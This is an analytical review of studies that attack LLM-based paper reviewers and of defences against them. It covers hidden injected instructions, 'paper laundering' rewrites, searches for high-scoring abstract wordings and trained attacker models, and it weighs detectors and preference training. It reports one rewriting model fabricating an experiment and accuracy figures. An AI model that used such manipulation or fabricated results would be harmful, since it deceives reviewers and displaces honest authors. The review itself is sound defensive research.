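Two of the systems gave these rejected papers an average score above 6 even without manipulation. Many would therefore have passed the cutoff of 6 that the AI Scientist's developers chose, so the ceiling effect probably applies here too.

The small average rise for Teo and colleagues' own system is misleading. The system detected the hidden text in 8 of the 50 papers and usually flagged it as a serious ethical violation. The resulting low scores offset rises for other papers. If those eight papers had each received a 2, for example, the other 42 would have averaged about 7.6, more than a point above the clean average. The standard deviation also tripled, from 0.67 to 2.10, which supports this explanation. In the 84% of papers where the system missed the hidden text, scores probably rose by much more than the overall average of 0.26 points.

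By contrast, the average score from The AI Scientist's reviewer rose by 1.32 points while the standard deviation fell from 1.16 to 0.66. With scores closer together, ties are more likely and there is less information for ranking.

The same text raised AgentReview's own scores by 0.43 points, but it raised the scores that GPT-4.1 inferred from AgentReview's written reviews by 1.68. A conference that collects only written reviews, as AAAI does, could therefore receive much more favorable reviews even when a test of the system's own scores shows little effect.

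### Rewriting whole papers

Baumann and colleagues tested their "paper laundering" on 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. They gave a model each paper and an AI review of it, and the model rewrote the paper in one attempt, for about 25 cents. The reviewing model then scored the new version.

They repeated this with four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 combinations. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and every reviewing model raised scores more often than it lowered them. The two GPT reviewers tended to raise scores more than Claude did. Since GPT models wrote all the rewrites, this fits earlier evidence that models prefer their own style.

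Luck is unlikely to explain the average gain, because the papers were a random sample and each got only one rewrite. The gain's practical effect depends on how many reviews come from a model. If a model writes one of four reviews, the gain raises a paper's average score by only 0.11, but if it writes all four, the full 0.45 could lift a borderline paper over a cutoff.

The experiment does not provide an FPR, since Baumann and colleagues did not apply a cutoff or separate accepted from rejected papers. GPT-5.1 gave the original papers 7.3 on average and human reviewers gave them 4.3, so with a cutoff of 6 GPT-5.1 would probably have accepted many undeserving papers even before the rewriting. The rewriting raised some papers' scores and lowered others, so it probably changed their order, but its effect on rank is also unknown.

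Style alone cannot explain the average gain either. Baumann and colleagues counted words and found 78% more hedging words, such as "may", and 45% more emphatic ones, such as "robust", among the words added than among those removed. They also read five papers that had gained at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but the model had fabricated an experiment and its accuracy figures in one paper and added a theorem without a proof to another. Its instructions were to fix every weakness in the review, which it could not honestly do where the fix required new experiments.

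### Searching for the best wording

An author with access to a reviewing model can also try many versions and keep the one that scores best. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) measured the gain from varying only the abstract this way. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed 128 papers for each of five conferences, all posted publicly but not accepted by the conference in question.

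For ICLR, the original papers scored 4.2 out of 10 on average, and versions with an ordinary paraphrase of the abstract scored 4.6. The best wordings scored between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model wrote them and what it had to work from. Three doctoral students compared 64 of the abstracts with the originals and judged that the chosen wordings kept the meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrases did.

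Some of this gain comes from luck. A model can score the same text differently from one run to the next, so the highest of many scores is likely to be partly a fluke, even though Kaneko averaged eight scores for each version. A better test is to score the chosen wording with a model that did not choose it. In that test, the average across the five conferences, which use different scales, rose from 2.7 to between 3.2 and 3.8. When the same model chose and scored the wording, it rose to between 4.2 and 4.5.

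Between a third and three fifths of the gain therefore carried over to another model. Some of the rest was probably luck, and some probably came from wording that worked only on the first model. The part that carried over matters more in practice, because authors seldom know which model will review their paper.

None of the papers had been accepted at the conference, so the share passing a cutoff would be close to a true FPR, but Kaneko reports only average scores. The sample would also exaggerate how much manipulation raises the FPR. It includes only papers that the models originally scored below half the maximum, so the FPR without manipulation would be zero at any higher cutoff. At a real conference, a model would already pass some undeserving papers, leaving fewer for manipulation to add.

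An older result may explain why changing only the abstract can have such a large effect. When Ye and colleagues gave three GPT-4o reviewing systems only the title, abstract and introduction of each paper, the average ratings were 5.11, 3.36 and 5.76, compared with 5.34, 3.41 and 5.82 for whole papers. Similar averages do not prove that each paper received a similar rating, but they suggest that the opening pages heavily influenced these systems.

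*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested even smaller changes, such as misspellings, synonyms and restyled sentences. The reviewers were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two open models of the same period, all now superseded. The paper reports that the attacks succeeded 71% to 92% of the time on 523 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2023.

An attack counted towards that success rate if it raised the sum of a paper's eight scores by at least one point. Each model gave scores for qualities such as originality and clarity, as well as an overall score. The sum rose by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points, or 0.3 to 0.6 points per score. Lin and colleagues also searched through dozens of versions for the one with the largest rise, so luck could account for many of the successes. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these models were sensitive to trivial changes, but it does not show how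 many papers would have crossed an acceptance cutoff.

### Manipulation or editing

Whether rewording is manipulation or legitimate editing affects how researchers should measure the FPR. The human reference judgment applies to the original text and may be out of date for a reworded version. If human reviewers rejected a paper partly because they could not follow it, a clear rewrite might deserve acceptance, and counting that acceptance as a false positive would be a mistake.

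Researchers could settle the question by asking human reviewers to score both versions without knowing which was which. If the human scores rose as much as the model's, the rewrite would have improved the presentation, but if only the model's score rose, the author would have exploited a weakness of the model. Baumann, Kaneko and Lin and their colleagues did not make this comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

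Most of the evidence suggests that the gains are not due to better writing. In Kaneko's experiment, ordinary paraphrases raised scores only a little, and most of the increase came from searching for wordings that the model scored higher. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, misspellings and punctuation errors, which don't improve a paper, raised scores almost as often as synonyms did.

Li and colleagues also found that models criticize unclear writing less often than humans do. Clarity made up a share of GPT-5.4's listed weaknesses that was 15 percentage points smaller than its share of humans'. GPT-5.4 was one of the reviewers that rewarded Baumann and colleagues' rewrites. If it rewarded them for being clearer, it would be expected to criticize unclear writing more often. This is weak evidence that it rewarded something else, because a model can respond to clarity without mentioning it.

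Baumann and colleagues discuss the objection that rewriting improves papers. They agree that AI can help with readability and grammar, but answer that their rewrites added no experiments, had no human oversight and aimed only to please an AI reviewer. This reply is strong where the model invented results but weaker for changes of style, since human authors also revise their papers to please reviewers without running new experiments.

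Their other reply, which applies whatever the author's motives, is that rewriting made the papers more alike. It raised the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions by 6.5%. If many authors did the same, the style a reviewing model favored could spread through a field, even if each rewrite made the paper clearer.

The boundary is even less clear for statements about a paper's limitations, which some conferences encourage. Ye and colleagues compared the limitations that authors disclosed in 500 papers with the criticisms in the reviews, and found 4.5 times as much overlap for GPT-4o's reviews as for human ones. An author could disclose a few minor weaknesses, expect the model to repeat them, and prepare answers in advance. Ye and colleagues call this implicit manipulation, but a reviewer or organizer could not distinguish it from honest disclosure. Their comparison does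 not show whether selective disclosure raises scores.

### Effects on a conference's ranking

Only Ye and colleagues' simulation measured how manipulation changes a conference's ranking. When they manipulated 5% of the reviews, about 12% of the papers in the top 30% lost their places there. Papers also lost their places in the control, which used LLM reviews of clean papers. Ye and colleagues show these losses as a curve and describe them as noticeably smaller. The effect of manipulation is the difference between the two results.

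Manipulated and clean LLM reviews probably harm different papers. GPT-4o's clean ratings were about 5.3, near the human average of about 5.2, while its manipulated ratings were close to 8. If a paper has four reviews averaging 6.5, replacing a typical one with a 5.3 lowers its average to 6.2, so clean LLM reviews mainly hurt strong papers that receive one. A paper averaging 5.5 would rise to about 6.1 if it received an 8 instead. Manipulated reviews therefore mainly help weaker papers, which harms good papers that did not receive one.

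The simulation also gives a rough estimate of how much one manipulated review helps a paper. About 5% of the lower-ranked papers moved into the top 30%. With three or four reviews per paper, the random replacement would have given 14% to 19% of the lower-ranked papers a manipulated review. If nearly all the papers that moved up had one, about a third of the lower-ranked papers with a manipulated review entered the top 30%.

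That is a large benefit from one review, although most papers that received one still did not get in because their other reviews were human. Newcomers came from every part of the ranking, including the bottom 30%. How far they climbed affects rank correlation, but the 12% figure does not measure it.

Manipulation also removed most of the useful information from the written reviews. Before manipulation, human reviewers had raised 55% of the criticisms that GPT-4o made of rejected or withdrawn papers, and 48% of those it made of accepted ones. Afterward, both figures fell to about 16%. More than 90% of the points in the hidden text appeared in the manipulated reviews. A committee member who distrusted the scores would therefore find little in the reviews to help separate good papers from bad ones.

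## An experiment that reports both measures under attack

*SafeReview* (Xin, Weng et al., 2026) measures both the false-positive rate (FPR) and rank correlation on the same papers, with and without manipulation. It develops a reviewer that resists hidden instructions, but first tests how much these instructions harm reviewers without that protection.

### The attack on DeepReviewer

Most of the tests used the open model DeepReviewer-14B. Zhu, Yang and colleagues trained it on 13,378 ICLR papers and their reviews (*DeepReview*, 2025). Given a paper, it writes four simulated reviews, each with a rating, and checks the criticisms against the paper. Xin and colleagues averaged the four ratings.

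Three small language models wrote the manipulated text, a few sentences per paper that steer the reviewer toward praise. Xin and colleagues had trained these models on 500 NeurIPS 2024 papers to raise DeepReviewer's scores. For each test paper, each model wrote its text in a single attempt, without seeing how DeepReviewer scored it.

The test set contains 1,286 papers. Xin and colleagues describe them all as ICLR 2024 papers, but Zhu and colleagues, who assembled the set, list 652 from ICLR 2024 and 634 from ICLR 2025. ICLR accepted 37.5% of them, so by its decisions 482 papers deserved acceptance and 804 did not.

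| Model that wrote the added text | Rho | Average score | Accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean papers) | 0.365 | 5.38 | 63.7% | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.359 | 5.56 | 63.0% | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.354 | 5.60 | 60.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.339 | 5.91 | 59.4% | 56.4% | 14.7% |

The largest of the three models, Qwen3 8B, did the most damage. With its text in the papers, the number of undeserving papers that DeepReviewer accepted rose from about 242 to 453. The number of deserving papers that it rejected fell from about 221 to 71, which offset most of the extra false positives, so accuracy fell by only 4.3 points. Balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 64%.

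Rho fell by 0.026, which could be chance, because its standard error with 1,286 papers is about 0.03. Comparing the same papers before and after the attack should give a more precise answer, but Xin and colleagues don't report a test of the difference. The FPR rose by 26 points, which is far too much to be chance, as each of the two rates has a standard error of less than 2 points.

Even the direction of the change in rho is uncertain. For papers manipulated by the strongest attacker and reviewed without a defense, the main results give a rho of 0.339, but an appendix gives 0.414. The rho for clean papers, 0.365, lies between the two. Xin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The safest reading is that the attack had no clear effect on DeepReviewer's ranking.

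The share of undeserving papers among those DeepReviewer accepted also rose only slightly, from about 48% before the attack to 52% afterward. The attack mainly made DeepReviewer more lenient, so it accepted many more papers, both deserving and undeserving.

### Scores that converge on 6

To find out how the attack works, Xin and colleagues examined the four ratings that DeepReviewer's simulated reviewers give each paper. On a subset of 140 papers, the average standard deviation of the four ratings fell from 0.88 without the added text to 0.09 with it. For at least half of these papers, all four reviewers gave the same rating, almost always 6, which Xin and colleagues describe as the lowest rating that crosses the acceptance threshold.

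Suppose a clean paper gets ratings of 4, 5, 6 and 6, for an average of 5.25. If all four ratings become 6, the paper gains only 0.75 points but now passes. A paper that already averages more than 6 passes without any change to its ratings. The ten-paper example in which every failing score became 6 showed the same pattern.

The attack barely changed how similar in meaning the four reviews of each paper were, which Xin and colleagues measured with software. The content of the reviews could still shift. In one case, DeepReviewer rated a clean paper 4.0 and criticized its unclear presentation, small experiments and lack of comparisons with standard methods. After the attack, it rated the paper 6.5 and praised the clarity of the writing. It still listed weaknesses, including limited experiments, but no longer criticized the presentation.

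The 140 papers are not typical of the test set. Xin and colleagues selected papers on which their defense later succeeded, so the attack had presumably worked on them first. The result therefore shows what happens when an attack succeeds, but not how often scores converge. DeepReviewer's ratings of these papers also varied more than usual before the attack. Across the whole test set, the average variance among its four ratings was 0.315, so the average standard deviation was at most 0.56.

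Xin and colleagues argue that using four reviewers makes an attack harder because the added text has to persuade all of them. This argument would be strong if the reviewers were independent, but a single model writes all four reviews in one response after reading the same manipulated text, so whatever sways one is likely to sway the others.

Unusual agreement among the ratings could still be a useful warning sign, since organizers can check for it without reference judgments. They would first need to know how often DeepReviewer gives four identical ratings to a paper that hasn't been manipulated.

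### Three commercial models

Xin and colleagues also tested text from their trained attacker on 300 papers reviewed by three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. They did not retrain the attacker for these models. Each cell gives the result for clean papers, then for manipulated ones:

| Reviewer | Rho | Average score | Accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.357 → 0.090 | 5.28 → 7.54 | 62.5% → 50.9% | 24.5% → 86.2% | 53.0% → 5.2% |
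| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.365 → 0.100 | 5.24 → 7.41 | 61.9% → 50.5% | 19.9% → 84.1% | 59.2% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.255 → 0.215 | 5.56 → 6.17 | 57.0% → 53.9% | 32.7% → 51.6% | 55.2% → 39.6% |

GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern as DeepReviewer. Its average score rose by about half a point and its FPR by 19 percentage points. Its rho fell by an amount that could easily be chance, since the standard error for 300 papers is about 0.06.

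The two Gemini models also lost most of their ability to rank papers. Their rhos fell by about 0.27, more than four standard errors, and both accepted more than 80% of the undeserving papers. A uniform rise in scores would not change rho, so the added text must have raised some papers' scores much more than others, or pushed many papers to the same score. Xin and colleagues don't report the spread of the scores, so it is unclear which happened.

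The contrast between the companies' models agrees with the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a hidden instruction raised many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's low scores and few of GPT-5.4's. But GPT-5.4 looks less safe here than in that experiment. Li and colleagues used one blunt command, whereas Xin and colleagues used text from a model trained to raise scores, and a reviewer that ignores a blunt command can evidently still respond to such text.

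### A cutoff that does not match the error rates

Interpreting these FPRs requires knowing how Xin and colleagues turned scores into decisions. According to an appendix, they accepted the top-scoring 33% of papers separately in each condition, to imitate a conference with a fixed number of places. That would be a quota, under which a general rise in scores does no harm.

A strict quota of that kind could not produce the reported error rates. A third of 1,286 papers is about 424 places, but the strongest attack produced about 453 false positives. Even if every accepted paper had been undeserving, the FPR could not have exceeded 53%, which is below the reported 56.4%.

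Each reviewer's acceptance rate follows from its error rates and the base rate. The base rate is 37.5% for DeepReviewer's test set. Xin and colleagues do not give one for the 300 papers, but their accuracy figures and error rates imply about 46% in all six conditions.

| Reviewer | Clean papers accepted | Manipulated papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer (text by Qwen3 8B) | 39% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 90% |
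| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 56% |

Ties could explain some of this. If many papers share the cutoff score and the rule accepts all of them, the acceptance rate exceeds 33%. For DeepReviewer to accept 67%, at least 440 papers would have to tie at the cutoff. That is a lot, but it is conceivable given the convergence on 6. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than half of the 300 papers would have to tie.

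But ties cannot explain why Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 30% of the clean papers. A rule that accepts every paper at or above the 33% mark always accepts at least 33%. A rule that accepts only papers above the mark can accept less than 33% but never more, so it would not fit the other results. The acceptance rates that Xin and colleagues report while training their defense start at 64% and end at 31%, so neither rule fits them.

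A cutoff that stayed the same under attack would fit much better. Every reviewer accepted 30% to 39% of clean papers, as expected if each cutoff was set from clean scores and left unchanged. The description of 6 as the lowest accepting rating also suggests a fixed cutoff. The reason given in the appendix for its choice is that attacked reviewers had a median score of 7.0, but that is hard to reconcile with the convergence on 6 and with DeepReviewer's average of at most 5.91.

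Two smaller discrepancies don't affect the main result. The 33% figure is the acceptance rate in Zhu and colleagues' training data, not in the test set. The results for Llama's text imply a base rate of 43%, but the known base rate is 37.5%, which would give an accuracy of 62.3% instead of 63.0%.

If the cutoff was fixed, the near doubling of DeepReviewer's FPR shows what happens to a conference with a pass mark. Under a quota, its FPR would probably have stayed near 30%, because the order of the papers hardly changed. The Gemini models' FPR would still have risen, from 20–25% on clean papers to roughly a third if there were places for a third of the papers, because a ranking that is close to random admits undeserving papers at about the same rate as all papers. That is still far below 86%.

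### The ranking of accepted papers

Xin and colleagues also calculated rho separately for accepted and rejected ICLR papers. When the papers contained manipulated text, DeepReviewer's rho was 0.346 among rejected papers but 0.013 among accepted ones. The researchers conclude that the attack destroyed the ranking of strong papers by raising weak papers' scores into the same range.

The figures don't support that explanation. Rho among accepted papers depends only on those papers' scores, so inflating rejected papers' scores cannot change it. The attack could have changed the accepted papers' scores, but showing this would require rho for the same papers without manipulation, which Xin and colleagues do not report.

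That clean rho may have been low as well. Accepted papers have similar human scores, so they are harder to rank, and both newer models and human committees have struggled to rank the best papers. With about 480 papers, a rho of 0.013 shows that DeepReviewer had little or no ability to rank the accepted papers under attack, but the attack may not have been the cause.

The calculation also used either one of the weaker attacks or a different sample. DeepReviewer's scores in it averaged 5.83 for accepted papers and 5.43 for rejected ones, so the overall average must fall between those two figures, below the 5.91 average under the strongest attack.

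The small gap between those two averages helps explain why a modest rise in scores had such a large effect. Human reviewers rated the accepted papers 1.79 points higher than the rejected ones, but DeepReviewer rated them only 0.40 points higher. The strongest attack raised DeepReviewer's average score by 0.53 points, which is more than that gap.

### Whether clean correlation predicts resistance

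Developers usually promote an LLM reviewer by citing its correlation with human scores on unmanipulated papers. If a high correlation also meant that the reviewer was hard to manipulate, they could skip testing its resistance, which takes extra work and requires attack text.

The results for the three commercial models suggest the opposite. The Gemini models had higher rhos on clean papers, but these fell by almost three quarters under attack, while GPT-5.4's rho started lowest and fell by about a sixth. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because it comes from three models, two of them from the same family. With only 300 papers, the difference of about 0.1 in clean rho could also be due to chance. DeepReviewer doesn't fit the pattern, since its clean rho was as high as Gemini 3 Flash's and barely changed under attack.

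An earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests the opposite relationship. They added a fixed instruction to papers reviewed by DeepReviewer and four general-purpose models. Xin and colleagues reprint the results and put the sample at 100 ICLR 2025 papers. The clean rhos below are from Zhu and colleagues' separate test of ranking on ICLR 2025 papers:

| Reviewer | Clean rho | Average score, clean | Average score, manipulated | Rise |
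|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 0.40 | 5.38 | 5.69 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.32 | 6.68 | 7.28 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.26 | 4.23 | 8.49 | 4.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.08 | 6.76 | 8.17 | 1.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.02 | 5.55 | 7.01 | 1.46 |

The two reviewers that ranked clean papers best had the smallest score inflation. Across all five, the rank correlation between clean rho and score inflation is −0.7, but with so few reviewers, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about a quarter of the time. The Gemini model breaks the pattern, with a middling rho and by far the largest inflation.

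Zhu and colleagues attribute DeepReviewer's resistance to its several stages of reasoning. They did not test the same model without those stages, so its training on real ICLR ratings could equally be responsible. If a model has learned to score most papers near 5 or 6, its scores may rise only slightly because it seldom gives high ones. Teo and colleagues offer this explanation for the small rise in AgentReview's own scores, which usually fell between 4 and 6.

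The later attack by Xin and colleagues shows why a small rise in the average score is not very reassuring. It raised DeepReviewer's average by only 0.2 points more than the fixed instruction had, yet it nearly doubled the FPR. Zhu and colleagues did not report an FPR for their attack, so its rise of 0.31 may already have caused many undeserving papers to be accepted.

A reviewer can rank honest papers well and still be open to manipulation. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports clean rhos of 0.56 to 0.58 for three AI reviewers, well above any in Xin and colleagues' tests. Revising only the papers' presentation raised their scores by an average of 1.21 points on ICLR's scale, far more than the scores varied when the same model reviewed a paper repeatedly. Because the three rhos are so similar, the experiment can't show whether better ranking brings any protection.

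Clean rho also varies between tests of the same model. GPT-5.4 had a rho of 0.255 in Xin and colleagues' test but 0.60 in Georgantas's, which used different papers and a full reviewing system. If changing the instructions and sample can change rho that much, it is a poor basis for predicting how the model will respond to text that appears in neither sample.

### Tests on reviews, summaries and answers

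Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared scoring methods more systematically in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, testing them for agreement with people and for resistance to manipulation. The methods scored reviews, summaries and answers to questions, not research papers. They compared each text with a reference text on the same subject, such as another review of the same paper.

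The study used three datasets of peer reviews or peer grading, two of summaries and two of answers. Four of the seven include numerical human ratings, which Xu and colleagues used to calculate Spearman's rho. They then altered the texts in two ways. Manipulations, such as rephrasing a text, adding empty filler or making its claims more extreme, added no relevant information, so they should not have raised the score. Degradations, such as deleting every other sentence, removed information and should have lowered it.

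They compared LLM judges, which are models asked directly for a score, with methods built on mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. The most successful of these methods works in three steps:

1. A model divides the reference text into individual claims.
2. It checks which of those claims the text under evaluation supports.
3. It does the same with claims from references on unrelated subjects, and the method subtracts the second share from the first.

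Suppose a review supports 60% of the claims in another review of the same paper and 10% of the claims in reviews of unrelated papers. Its score is the difference, 0.5. Adding generic praise might raise the shares to 65% and 15%, which would leave the score unchanged.

The theoretical basis is the data-processing inequality. Under this theorem, rewriting a text without learning anything new about its subject cannot increase the text's mutual information with the reference. In practice, a model only estimates the mutual information. If the estimate of the average is never wrong by more than ε, rewriting can raise the average score by at most 2ε. Nothing guarantees that ε is small for unusual text, so Xu and colleagues still had to test the methods.

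| Scoring method | Mean rho on four datasets | Manipulations that raised scores, of 30 | Degradations not penalized, of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0.48 | 19 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.47 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.44 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.42 | 26 | 10 |
| Mutual information, word by word | 0.30 | 7 | 5 |
| Mutual information, claim by claim | 0.28 | 0 | 3 |
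| Mutual information, whole text | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |

An LLM judge had the highest rho on every dataset with numerical human ratings, yet manipulation raised each judge's scores in more than half of the tests. Across all seven methods, the ones that agreed better with people were generally easier to manipulate. But among the four LLM judges, the two with the highest rhos had the fewest failures. Clean rho might therefore be mildly informative to a developer choosing between LLM judges, but it would mislead one choosing between different kinds of scoring method.

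Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the 30 manipulation tests as a judge but none when it checked individual claims, so the underlying model was not the main source of the weakness.

GPT-4o mini failed every manipulation test on the three peer-review datasets. Its scores rose whether the rewriting made a text more favorable, more critical, more hedged or more extreme. Some of these changes are opposites, so the model was probably responding to something all the rewritten texts shared, such as a more polished style.

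Comparing whole texts produced no failures under manipulation, but it failed to penalize 15 of the 37 degradations and had a rho of only 0.04 on one peer-grading dataset. Scores are hard to inflate when a method barely responds to a text's content, so resistance alone doesn't show that the method reviews well. The claim-by-claim method is more convincing because it resisted manipulation and still penalized nearly all the degradations.

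A method passed a manipulation test if its average score did not rise by a statistically significant amount, so a method with zero failures may still have given slightly inflated scores that noise concealed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their mutual-information scores vary with the model's answers and the choice of unrelated references. Some of the LLM judges' failures were also small. On ICLR 2026 reviews, rephrasing raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by a quarter of a standard deviation.

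The claim-by-claim method would be hard to use on research papers. It gives a text a higher score for agreeing with a reference, and a new paper has no reference that already contains its findings. A conference could use the method to assess reviews, for example by checking whether an AI-written review raises the same points as a human review of the same paper. Organizers would still have to test an LLM reviewer on manipulated papers to learn how well it resists them.

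## Defences that cut false positives and what they do to the ranking

A defence can lower the false-positive rate (FPR) without telling manipulated papers from honest ones, by making the reviewer reject more papers of both kinds. This raises the false-negative rate (FNR) and lowers the rank correlation (rho).

### What a detector does to honest papers

PromptGuard 2 is a small, open-source model that Meta trained on a large collection of known attacks to detect attacks on language models in text. It doesn't review papers, so a conference needs a rule for scoring the ones it flags. Xin and colleagues gave every flagged paper a 1, the lowest score, and left the other scores unchanged. In the ten-paper example, the same rule brought rho close to zero when the detector flagged the wrong papers.

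Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested nine detectors on 100 rejected ICLR 2024 papers, with and without a hidden instruction that posed as a message from the organizers. Most of the detectors either flagged many clean papers or missed many manipulated ones:

| Detector | Clean papers flagged | Manipulated papers missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 68% | 0% |
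| Attention Tracker | 53% | 9% |
| PromptGuard, first version | 2% | 56% |
| PIShield | 0% | 42% |
| EVD | 0% | 100% |

With the lowest-score rule, DataSentinel would give every paper a 1. The reviewer's FPR would be zero and its FNR 100%, and the scores would no longer rank the papers.

PromptGuard 2 would do similar harm less visibly. Suppose a conference used it with DeepReviewer, the model that Xin and colleagues tested, and nobody cheated. If the detector flags 68% of good and bad papers alike, only 32% of the papers that DeepReviewer would have accepted still get in. When a random share f of papers drops to the lowest score and the rest keep their order, rho is multiplied by (1 − f)² / √(1 − f³), which is 0.12 here. The results would be roughly:

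| | DeepReviewer alone | With a detector that flags 68% |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 30% | 10% |
| FNR | 46% | 83% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 63% |
| Rho | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The FPR falls by two thirds and accuracy barely moves, although the reviewer now rejects five of every six deserving papers.

### PromptGuard 2 in the SafeReview tests

Xin and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2 on manipulated papers. The detector can read only 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and their papers averaged about 10,000. They therefore split each paper into overlapping windows and flagged the paper if the estimated probability of an attack exceeded 0.5 in any window. An honest paper thus has many chances to be flagged by mistake. If each window had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, for example, checking 25 independent windows per paper would flag about 12% of honest papers.

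They report an FPR of 10.6%, an FNR of 88.1% and a rho of 0.270, compared with a rho of 0.414 without the detector. They conclude that PromptGuard 2 gets its low FPR by rejecting papers aggressively. To check that the result did not depend on the threshold of 0.5, they also tried two higher ones:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | 0.270 | 0.301 | 0.332 |
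| FPR | 10.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| FNR | 88.1% | 91.1% | 93.8% |

The two error rates move in the opposite direction from what accept-or-reject decisions should produce. A higher threshold makes the detector less sensitive, so fewer papers get a 1 and more should be accepted, which should raise the FPR and lower the FNR. But the reported rates imply that the reviewer accepts 11% of papers at the lowest threshold and only 6% at the highest. Neither a fixed cutoff nor a quota would produce that drop.

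The rates make sense if the detector flagged 10.6% of clean papers and missed 88.1% of manipulated ones. A less sensitive detector raises fewer false alarms and misses more attacks, as in the table.

The reported rho of 0.270 supports this explanation. Without a defense, DeepReviewer accepted about 60% to 70% of papers under the two Qwen attacks. To cut that rate to 11%, PromptGuard 2 would have had to flag roughly 80% of them, and rho would have dropped to about 0.02. If it flagged only 11.9% of the manipulated papers, random flagging would give a rho of about 0.32, much closer to the reported value. This is an inference, because Xin and colleagues do not describe the rates this way.

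If this reading is right, PromptGuard 2 flagged few papers rather than too many, and it flagged manipulated papers hardly more often than clean ones. Those flags damaged the ranking because they fell on good and bad papers alike. Against the strongest attack, it would have lowered the FPR of the decisions only from 56% to about 50%, while raising the FNR from 15% to about 25%. PromptGuard 2 is a poor defense on either reading, but on this one its 10.6% is not comparable with the other defenses' FPRs.

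The attack text may explain why PromptGuard 2 caught every manipulated paper in *LongPIBench* but so few here. Liu, Jia and colleagues used a blunt message, while Xin and colleagues used a model trained to write subtler text. The difference on clean papers (68% flagged versus 10.6%) is harder to explain, because both teams used ICLR submissions.

False-positive rates vary greatly with the kind of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of harmless outputs from software tools. The two sizes of PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.6% and 0.0% of those outputs. A conference therefore has to measure false positives on its own submissions.

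### Warnings and one-off training

The simplest defence is to instruct the reviewing model not to obey text in the paper. With this warning, DeepReviewer had an FPR of 43.6% and a rho of 0.365 under attack. Xin and colleagues say that this comparison used their strongest attacker, but its SafeReview figures match their results for Qwen3 4B, which was not the strongest. Against the Qwen3 4B attacker, the undefended FPR was 48.3% and rho was 0.354, so the warning helped only slightly. In *LongPIBench*, a warning made no difference, and every paper with the hidden instruction still received a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9.

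Preference training changes the model itself. Xin and colleagues had DeepReviewer review a clean paper and a manipulated version of it. They then trained it, when reading the manipulated version, to prefer the review it had written for the clean one. One-off training does this once, with text from a single attacker. SafeReview repeats it against new attackers. Each cell below gives the result with no defense, with one-off training and with SafeReview:

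| Model that wrote the added text | Rho | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.359 / 0.343 / 0.392 | 42.6% / 40.6% / 37.0% | 29.5% / 30.4% / 34.4% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.354 / 0.343 / 0.409 | 48.3% / 40.5% / 38.2% | 25.9% / 37.5% / 33.7% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.339 / 0.349 / 0.396 | 56.4% / 46.6% / 45.3% | 14.7% / 28.2% / 21.6% |

One-off training lowered the FPR against all three attackers but also lowered rho against two of them. The drops in rho are small enough to be chance, so the training probably made the reviewer stricter without changing the ranking much. Against Qwen3 4B, the share of papers accepted fell from 58% to 49%, and the FNR rose by more than the FPR fell. Organizers could get much the same result by raising the cutoff.

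Xin and colleagues also compared SafeReview with SecAlign, an existing defence that trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. SecAlign's FPR (40.5%) and rho (0.343) are identical to those of one-off training against Qwen3 4B. The two methods are similar, and Xin and colleagues may have used one set of results for both. Either way, the comparison provides no separate evidence about SecAlign.

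Liu, Jia and colleagues tested a later version, MetaSecAlign 8B, and found that its protection disappears in long documents. The attack succeeded 0% of the time when the model saw only a paper's abstract, 2% when it also saw two more sections, and 100% when it saw the full paper. One table gives 78% for full papers, but that equals the average across the study's four tasks, which include screening résumés and summarizing emails. They did not test the larger version of MetaSecAlign, which may do better.

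### Repeated training

In each of SafeReview's three rounds, Xin and colleagues train an attacker to raise the current reviewer's scores, then train the reviewer on new text from that attacker. They do this to keep the reviewer from learning to resist only one style of attack.

SafeReview's advantage over one-off training is clearer in rho (0.05 to 0.07 higher) than in the FPR (1.3 to 3.6 points lower). Against Qwen3 4B, both methods accept about 49% of papers, but SafeReview accepts about 18 fewer undeserving papers and 18 more deserving ones out of 1,286, a small but real improvement in choosing papers. Against Llama, its FPR is lower but its FNR is higher by a similar amount, so the reviewer mainly became stricter.

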